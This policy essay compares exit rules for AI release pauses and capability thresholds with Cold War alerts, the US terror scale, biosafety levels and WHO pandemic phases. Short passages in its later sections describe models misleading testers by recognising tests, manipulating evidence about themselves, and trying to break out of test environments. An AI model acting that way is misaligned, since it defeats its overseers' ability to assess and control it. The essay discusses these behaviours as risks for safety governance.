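Nikita Khrushchev announced on 28 October 1962 that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, but the US Strategic Air Command stayed on high alert well into November. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of departing ships, where Soviet crews had uncovered them. The United States and the Soviet Union then argued over Soviet bombers in Cuba that could carry nuclear weapons. President Kennedy lifted the naval blockade on 20 November, after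 Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers too, and the Soviet Union ended its own alert at about the same time.

The two sides de-escalated in steps, and the Americans could check much of what the Soviet Union did before taking the next step. They also had a clear-cut condition to wait for, the removal of the missiles and bombers from Cuba.

In 1957 the Air Force began keeping some of its bombers armed and ready to take off. This alert had no such exit and lasted 34 years, until President George H. W. Bush ordered the bombers off alert on 27 September 1991 and sent their weapons into storage. The Soviet Union's eastern European alliance had dissolved that summer and a coup by Soviet hardliners had failed, so a surprise attack seemed much less likely. A week later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures for Soviet bombers and took about 500 land-based missiles off alert.

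Neither leader waited for a treaty or inspections. Bush could accept the risk of moving first because crews could load the weapons again if relations got worse, and missile submarines remained at sea in the meantime.

### The terror scale that never reached green

The Bush administration introduced a colour-coded scale for the risk of terrorist attacks in March 2002. It ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level started at yellow and moved between yellow and orange, never falling to blue or green. The administration used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange until the scale ended in 2011.

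An official who lowered the alert level had little to gain, because few people would notice if nothing happened. But the official would be blamed if an attack followed, even if the higher level would not have prevented it. Most of the expense of staying at a higher level fell on others. In 2003 American mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security during an orange alert and the start of the Iraq war.

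The scale also gave people little to act on. People learned from an orange alert that the risk was high, but usually not where, when or what to do about it. In 2009, a government-appointed review panel reported that the system had lost much of the public's confidence.

Its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began in April 2011. Each alert describes a particular threat and expires on a set date unless officials extend it. Officials therefore have to give a reason for keeping an alert in place, and can let it expire without anyone taking the blame for declaring the danger over.

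The new system had the opposite problem at first, as the government issued no alerts under it for more than four years. In December 2015 the government added a lower category, the bulletin, for general trends that did not meet the standard for an alert. It renewed or replaced many of these bulletins as they expired. An end date forces officials to reconsider a warning, but they can still decide to extend it each time.

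### Why a capability rarely goes away

The bombers came off alert because the adversary had become less threatening, and a terror alert can lapse when police break up the plot behind it. An AI model usually keeps a dangerous ability, and may become more useful to an attacker as people find better prompts and tools for it. A developer can withdraw the model and delete the weights, but other copies will remain if it has already published them or someone has stolen them. Competitors will probably build models with the same ability anyway.

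A developer therefore needs a different reason to stand down, such as better safeguards. If a company paused a release because its filters were too weak, it can end the pause once engineers improve them, even though the model is as capable as before. It has to keep the improved filters in place afterward.

The other reason is better evidence. A developer that took precautions because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold may later learn that it had not. The laboratory trial of novices using 2025 models provided some evidence of this kind. But such a result applies to the models in the trial, and the company is usually selling stronger ones by the time the result is available. It may justify lifting restrictions on an old model while giving little reason to relax them on its successor.

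A company that holds back a model also loses revenue every week, while the officials who ran the terror scale had little to lose by leaving the level at yellow. The terror scale needed something to bring the level down, but a pause at an AI company is more likely to end too soon. Outsiders therefore need to know beforehand what would justify ending it.

### What an exit rule would contain

Anthropic has given a reason for its release pause but has not published a measurable standard for ending it. A rule for such a pause might look like this, with invented details:

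| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for the restriction | The filters let through too many requests for help with weapons. |
| Evidence needed to lift it | Outside testers make 3,000 varied attempts to get such help, and none succeeds. |
| Who decides | A named executive, after reading an opinion from reviewers who did not build the filters. |
| Order of steps | Approved customers get the model first. Everyone else follows after a month without a serious failure. |
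| Review date | The executive reviews the pause every six weeks. It continues unless they decide to end it. |
| Reason to return | Someone gets past the filters, or a new test shows that the model is more dangerous than staff thought. |
| Publication | The company publishes the decision, the evidence and any objection from the reviewers. |

The example uses 3,000 attempts because, if the filters failed once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent attempts would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. A clean result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, but much weaker evidence if the testers kept trying variations on the same trick. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, which is why the example includes a gradual release and a way to reverse it.

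Whether a measure lapses or continues without a decision at its review date matters most when people are busy or disagree. Terror alerts expire because a stale warning has little value. If safeguards against weapons requests expired automatically too, a missed meeting could remove them while the danger remained. It is safer to keep restrictions that protect against a catastrophe in place until someone decides to lift them. An end date makes more sense for an emergency measure that is itself risky or very disruptive, such as cutting off every customer at once.

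Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days, whatever testers have learned by then. The proposed law would let an agency extend the law's own waiting period, but Amodei's outline does not specify what the agency would need to see before letting it end. Two weeks may be enough to run automated tests but not to finish a laboratory trial. A developer could list the checks that must be finished before the wait ends, and extend it if any are still running.

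## Where does the comparison with nuclear crises fail?

Many critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons for nuclear history to be a guide. Hatz answers several of them by name. Kaushik, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that software is hard to detect, and Boudreaux and colleagues point out that people disagree about the risks of AI.

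Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter mainly to people who want to copy a nuclear policy or institution. Deterrence theory can help describe exactly how a contest over AI differs from the Cold War, and a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still a useful warning. For example, researchers who studied how inspectors verify arms control treaties concluded that the same methods would work poorly for software, and some proposed controlling computer chips instead.

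Nuclear history can be instructive even where the parallel with AI fails. That is a good reason to study it, but if failed parallels also count as lessons, the analogy is almost impossible to refute. A stricter test is to identify the similarity each lesson relies on and give the lesson less weight where that similarity is missing.

### A capability is not an adversary's move

Each rung on Kahn's ladder is an action a government might choose, and most of Kahn's and Schelling's theory is about influencing that choice. An AI capability, however, is a property that testers find in a model. No threat will stop a model in training from learning to find software flaws, and nobody can negotiate the ability away afterwards. Ideas about resolve, bluffing and escalation dominance therefore do little to help a developer decide when to strengthen its safeguards. They still apply to how companies and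 governments treat one another, since those rivals choose whether to train, release or sabotage a model.

The case for holding back is also weaker for AI. Perroots had good reason in 1983 not to recommend an alert, because Soviet commanders might have responded to it, but putting better filters on a model does not make it more dangerous.

### Companies make the decisions

An American president commanded the country's bombers and could tell Soviet leaders what they were doing, but an official using the planned US–China channel might first have to ask a company what its model had done. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman contrasts today's AI companies with the scientists who built the first atomic bombs in state-imposed isolation. He warns that important military technology may now develop without the government's knowledge. In a crisis, a company might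 also refuse to share its technology or attack a foreign rival's computers on its own initiative.

Lessons about military command and hotlines apply less well to AI, at least while companies remain in charge. But Rehman points out that the US government took control of merchant shipping in the Second World War and could use emergency powers today to make AI companies support the military.

Private control also makes the history of nuclear power regulation more relevant. Companies run many nuclear power stations, and regulators can require them to show that an activity keeps certain risks below a set level. Some of the work Hatz reviewed recommends the same rule for AI developers. A regulator can inspect a company, fine it or withdraw its licence, which no outside body could do to Strategic Air Command.

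### Software is hard to observe and easy to copy

A newly trained AI model leaves no trace in the air like the radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British weather aircraft collected with paper filters in 1949. Even with this evidence, Rehman notes, some senior American officials did not believe their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw more intelligence.

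The lesson from Cuba is weaker for AI because it depends on each side being able to make a concession and watch the other respond. American aircraft could count the missiles on the decks of Soviet ships, but no photograph would show that a company had deleted a model or kept its promise to pause. Hatz reports a more hopeful view, from a study by Baker, that verification may become manageable if inspectors focus on chips and prepare their methods early.

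Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they emit no radiation for an inspector to detect. Sastry and colleagues, in work Hatz reviewed, point out that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no expense. Controlling chips might slow the development of the next model, but it could not recover one whose weights are already public.

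### Crossings take months

Officers who received a missile warning had minutes to judge it. Anthropic, by contrast, had nine months in 2026 between admitting that its research threshold was hard to rule out and announcing that it had met the threshold. A developer with that much time can commission a second test, consult outsiders and design a response to suit the case. The main argument for DEFCON's scripted packages is that nobody would have time to improvise, so it is weaker for AI.

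A missile warning was resolved within about half an hour, because by then it was clear whether warheads had landed. A dispute about a capability threshold may never be resolved as clearly, because a newer model arrives before people agree about the old one. Rehman expects that people would recognise even superintelligence only gradually. Cold War false alarms therefore offer little guidance on decisions that drag on because the evidence stays ambiguous.

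The nuclear comparison is closer when a running model does something dangerous, such as breaking into another company's computers, because staff may have only minutes to stop it. Yet plans for such an emergency are less developed than capability thresholds. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

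### Rivals do not agree on the danger

After Hiroshima, governments agreed on what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, even though they disagreed about what to do with such weapons. With AI, according to Somani and colleagues, there is no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be.

Even one company can change its mind about how to respond to a given capability. Anthropic originally planned to apply stronger safeguards to models that could copy themselves and operate on their own. In October 2024 it decided that the levels of ability it had in mind did not justify those safeguards and should only prompt more testing.

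This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to create a firebreak for AI. Schelling's adversaries could avoid poison gas without negotiating because each already knew what the other would regard as a limit. AI developers and governments would have to agree on a limit explicitly, and explain why it matters, before they could expect a rival to respect it.

A shared view of the danger is not enough to produce an agreement either. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

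### The model can affect the evidence

Sunlight reflected off clouds and radar echoes from the moon accidentally triggered false alarms in missile-warning systems. An AI model, by contrast, might mislead its testers because it recognises a test, and a more capable model may also help produce the evidence about itself. Anthropic expects that AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments by the time it reaches its research threshold. It recommends that developers then consider whether a model has manipulated key evidence.

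The advice to check one sensor against another is weaker at an AI company, because the model under test, the model that grades its answers and the model that summarises the results may all be versions of the same system. Three favourable reports could then be no better evidence than one. A developer can restore some independence by having people check a sample of the raw results, or by using a grader that another company trained. Models from different companies may still share weaknesses, though, if they were trained on similar data.

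### Were people careful or lucky?

A more basic problem with the nuclear evidence is that no false alarm has led to a nuclear war. Scott Sagan called the difficulty of interpreting such incidents "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase Ford (2010) takes up in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*. A close call may show that the safeguards caught an error as intended, or that people were lucky and the luck will eventually run out. Ford observes that defenders of current nuclear forces tend to be comfortable with the risks, while supporters of disarmament tend to credit luck.

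*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) argues that luck played a part in avoiding nuclear disaster. It examines thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Weiner (2023) describes the common assumption that deterrence "fails safe", which lets governments tolerate accidents as rare exceptions. Governments are wrong to tolerate them if the good outcomes were coincidences.

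By contrast, *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. Tertrais concludes that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that luck does not explain the absence of nuclear war.

The yearly risk of an accidental war depends on how often dangerous incidents happen and how likely each one is to end in war. A list of close calls helps estimate the first number, but the argument is about the second. Suppose each of the thirteen incidents had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of all thirteen ending peacefully would then be 0.9 to the thirteenth power, or about 25 percent. With a 1 in 100 chance each time, it would be about 88 percent. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should now favour the lower one, but still give the higher one a probability of about 22 percent. Real incidents also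 differ in how dangerous they were, which makes the record harder to interpret.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman suggests a way to learn more from the same incidents. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that lands on tails. A coin that falls flat at once is probably weighted towards tails, but the result is less reassuring if the coin teeters on its edge first. He thinks it clearly teetered in 1962, when the odds of war were between one in three and even, by Kennedy's later estimate.

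To judge how close a nuclear incident came to war, historians have to ask what stopped it and whether that would have worked with different people on duty. In June 1980, officers at several command posts doubted a warning because the sensors contradicted it, so another crew would probably have done the same. At Volk Field in 1962, an officer had to drive onto the runway and flash his lights to stop the pilots. The first case supports confidence in the warning system, while the second is closer to luck. Much of the disagreement about such incidents is over whether to count good judgement as a safeguard. It clearly helped, but a government cannot assume that everyone will show it.

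The list of incidents is also incomplete. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about China or North Korea, and warned that this does not mean those countries had no close calls. Rowan adds in *A Perfect Record* that the public knows little about how the United States assesses the risk of a nuclear accident. A country that releases its records may therefore look more accident-prone than one that keeps them secret.

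How people describe a near miss affects what they do next. Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, summarises research that distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people think they prevented, from "vulnerable" ones, which they attribute to luck. People who heard about a resilient near miss took substantially fewer precautions than people who had heard of none, while those who heard about a vulnerable one took about as many. An AI company that reports a breach mainly as a success for the staff who contained it could therefore make others less careful.

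AI developers can repeat some near misses to estimate how often they would recur, which is impossible for a nuclear crisis like that of October 1962. If a model tries to break out of a test environment, staff can recreate the situation a thousand times. If it tries again in 30 of those runs, the rate under those conditions is roughly 3%. That estimate could be too low if the model recognises the repetitions as a test.

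### Laboratory biosafety levels

Other graded systems avoid some of these problems, because their designers were not trying to influence an enemy. Examples include the biosafety levels that inspired Anthropic's original scheme and the pandemic phases of the World Health Organization (WHO).

| | Military alert level | Biosafety level | Pandemic phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | The readiness of one side's forces | The protection needed for particular work with a microbe | The worldwide spread of a new influenza virus |
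| When it changes | Within hours in a crisis | When the work changes or people learn more about the risk | As the virus spreads, over weeks or months |
| Who acts on it | Commands that receive an order | The laboratory | Each government |

There are four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 3, for microbes such as the one that causes tuberculosis, adds controlled airflow and tighter restrictions on entry. At level 4, which covers Ebola, staff work in suits with their own air supply or through gloves in sealed cabinets.

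A laboratory can keep these protections in place for years, whereas a high military alert wears out crews and aircraft. Lasting protections suit AI because a dangerous ability rarely goes away. The level depends on both the microbe and the work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American guidance allowed laboratories to test patient samples at level 2 but called for level 3 to grow the virus. Similarly, a model may need stronger controls when helping to train its successor than when answering customers' questions.

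Laboratory accidents also provide evidence, missing from the nuclear record, of what happens when a graded system fails. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS after colleagues took virus they wrongly believed was inactive out of a high-security laboratory. Nine people fell ill and one died. The high-security rules offered no protection once staff had misjudged the danger. OpenAI made a comparable mistake before the Hugging Face breach, when it underestimated its model and left it unmonitored.

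The comparison with biosafety also has limits. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it has before work begins, while a developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it. Research that alters viruses is a closer match, because it can also produce unexpected abilities. Laboratories try to keep microbes away from the public, whereas AI companies sell access to their models. Biosafety is therefore a better guide to protecting a model's weights than to releasing the model safely.

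### Pandemic phases

When a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in April 2009, the WHO was using a six-phase scale. In June it declared a pandemic, the top phase, which then required community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and in at least one other region (Medical Xpress, 2013). The scale tracked how far the virus had spread but not how ill it made people.

Governments had planned mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, whereas most people who caught H1N1 did not need hospital treatment. The WHO's pandemic declaration brought some vaccine contracts into force, so critics suspected that manufacturers had influenced it. An independent committee's review, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that the WHO had waited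 to declare a pandemic until widespread transmission was undeniable.

The committee did find the phases "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses. It also criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity, but accepted that severity is hard to judge early. In August 2009 American advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, roughly five times what researchers later estimated. The committee recommended measuring severity separately rather than adding it to the definition of a pandemic, since both affect what a government should do.

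A capability threshold has a similar gap, because it covers what a model can do but not how many people can use it or how well its safeguards work. A moderately capable model whose weights anyone can download may be more dangerous than a stronger one that a company guards carefully. Anthropic's published risk assessments try to account for access and safeguards, which is better than relying on the threshold alone.

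The WHO adopted a simpler scale in 2013 and stopped tying national measures to it. WHO (2013) explained that a global phase is an average, so one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017) encourages governments to act on their own assessment of the risk. DEFCON could not work this way, because its purpose was to get many commands to do the same thing. A similar scale for AI could give governments and companies a common description of the danger without requiring identical safeguards for very different models, but it would also leave any government or company free to do nothing.

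In September 2025, new rules gave the WHO a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The conditions for declaring one include a threat to health systems' capacity as well as the risk of international spread, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). The rules therefore take some account of how much harm a disease is doing. The committee had recommended that governments measure the severity of every influenza epidemic to gain experience with the methods before the next pandemic. Missile-warning officers had no small nuclear attacks against which to test their methods, but AI developers can compare their forecasts with the minor harms that released models cause.
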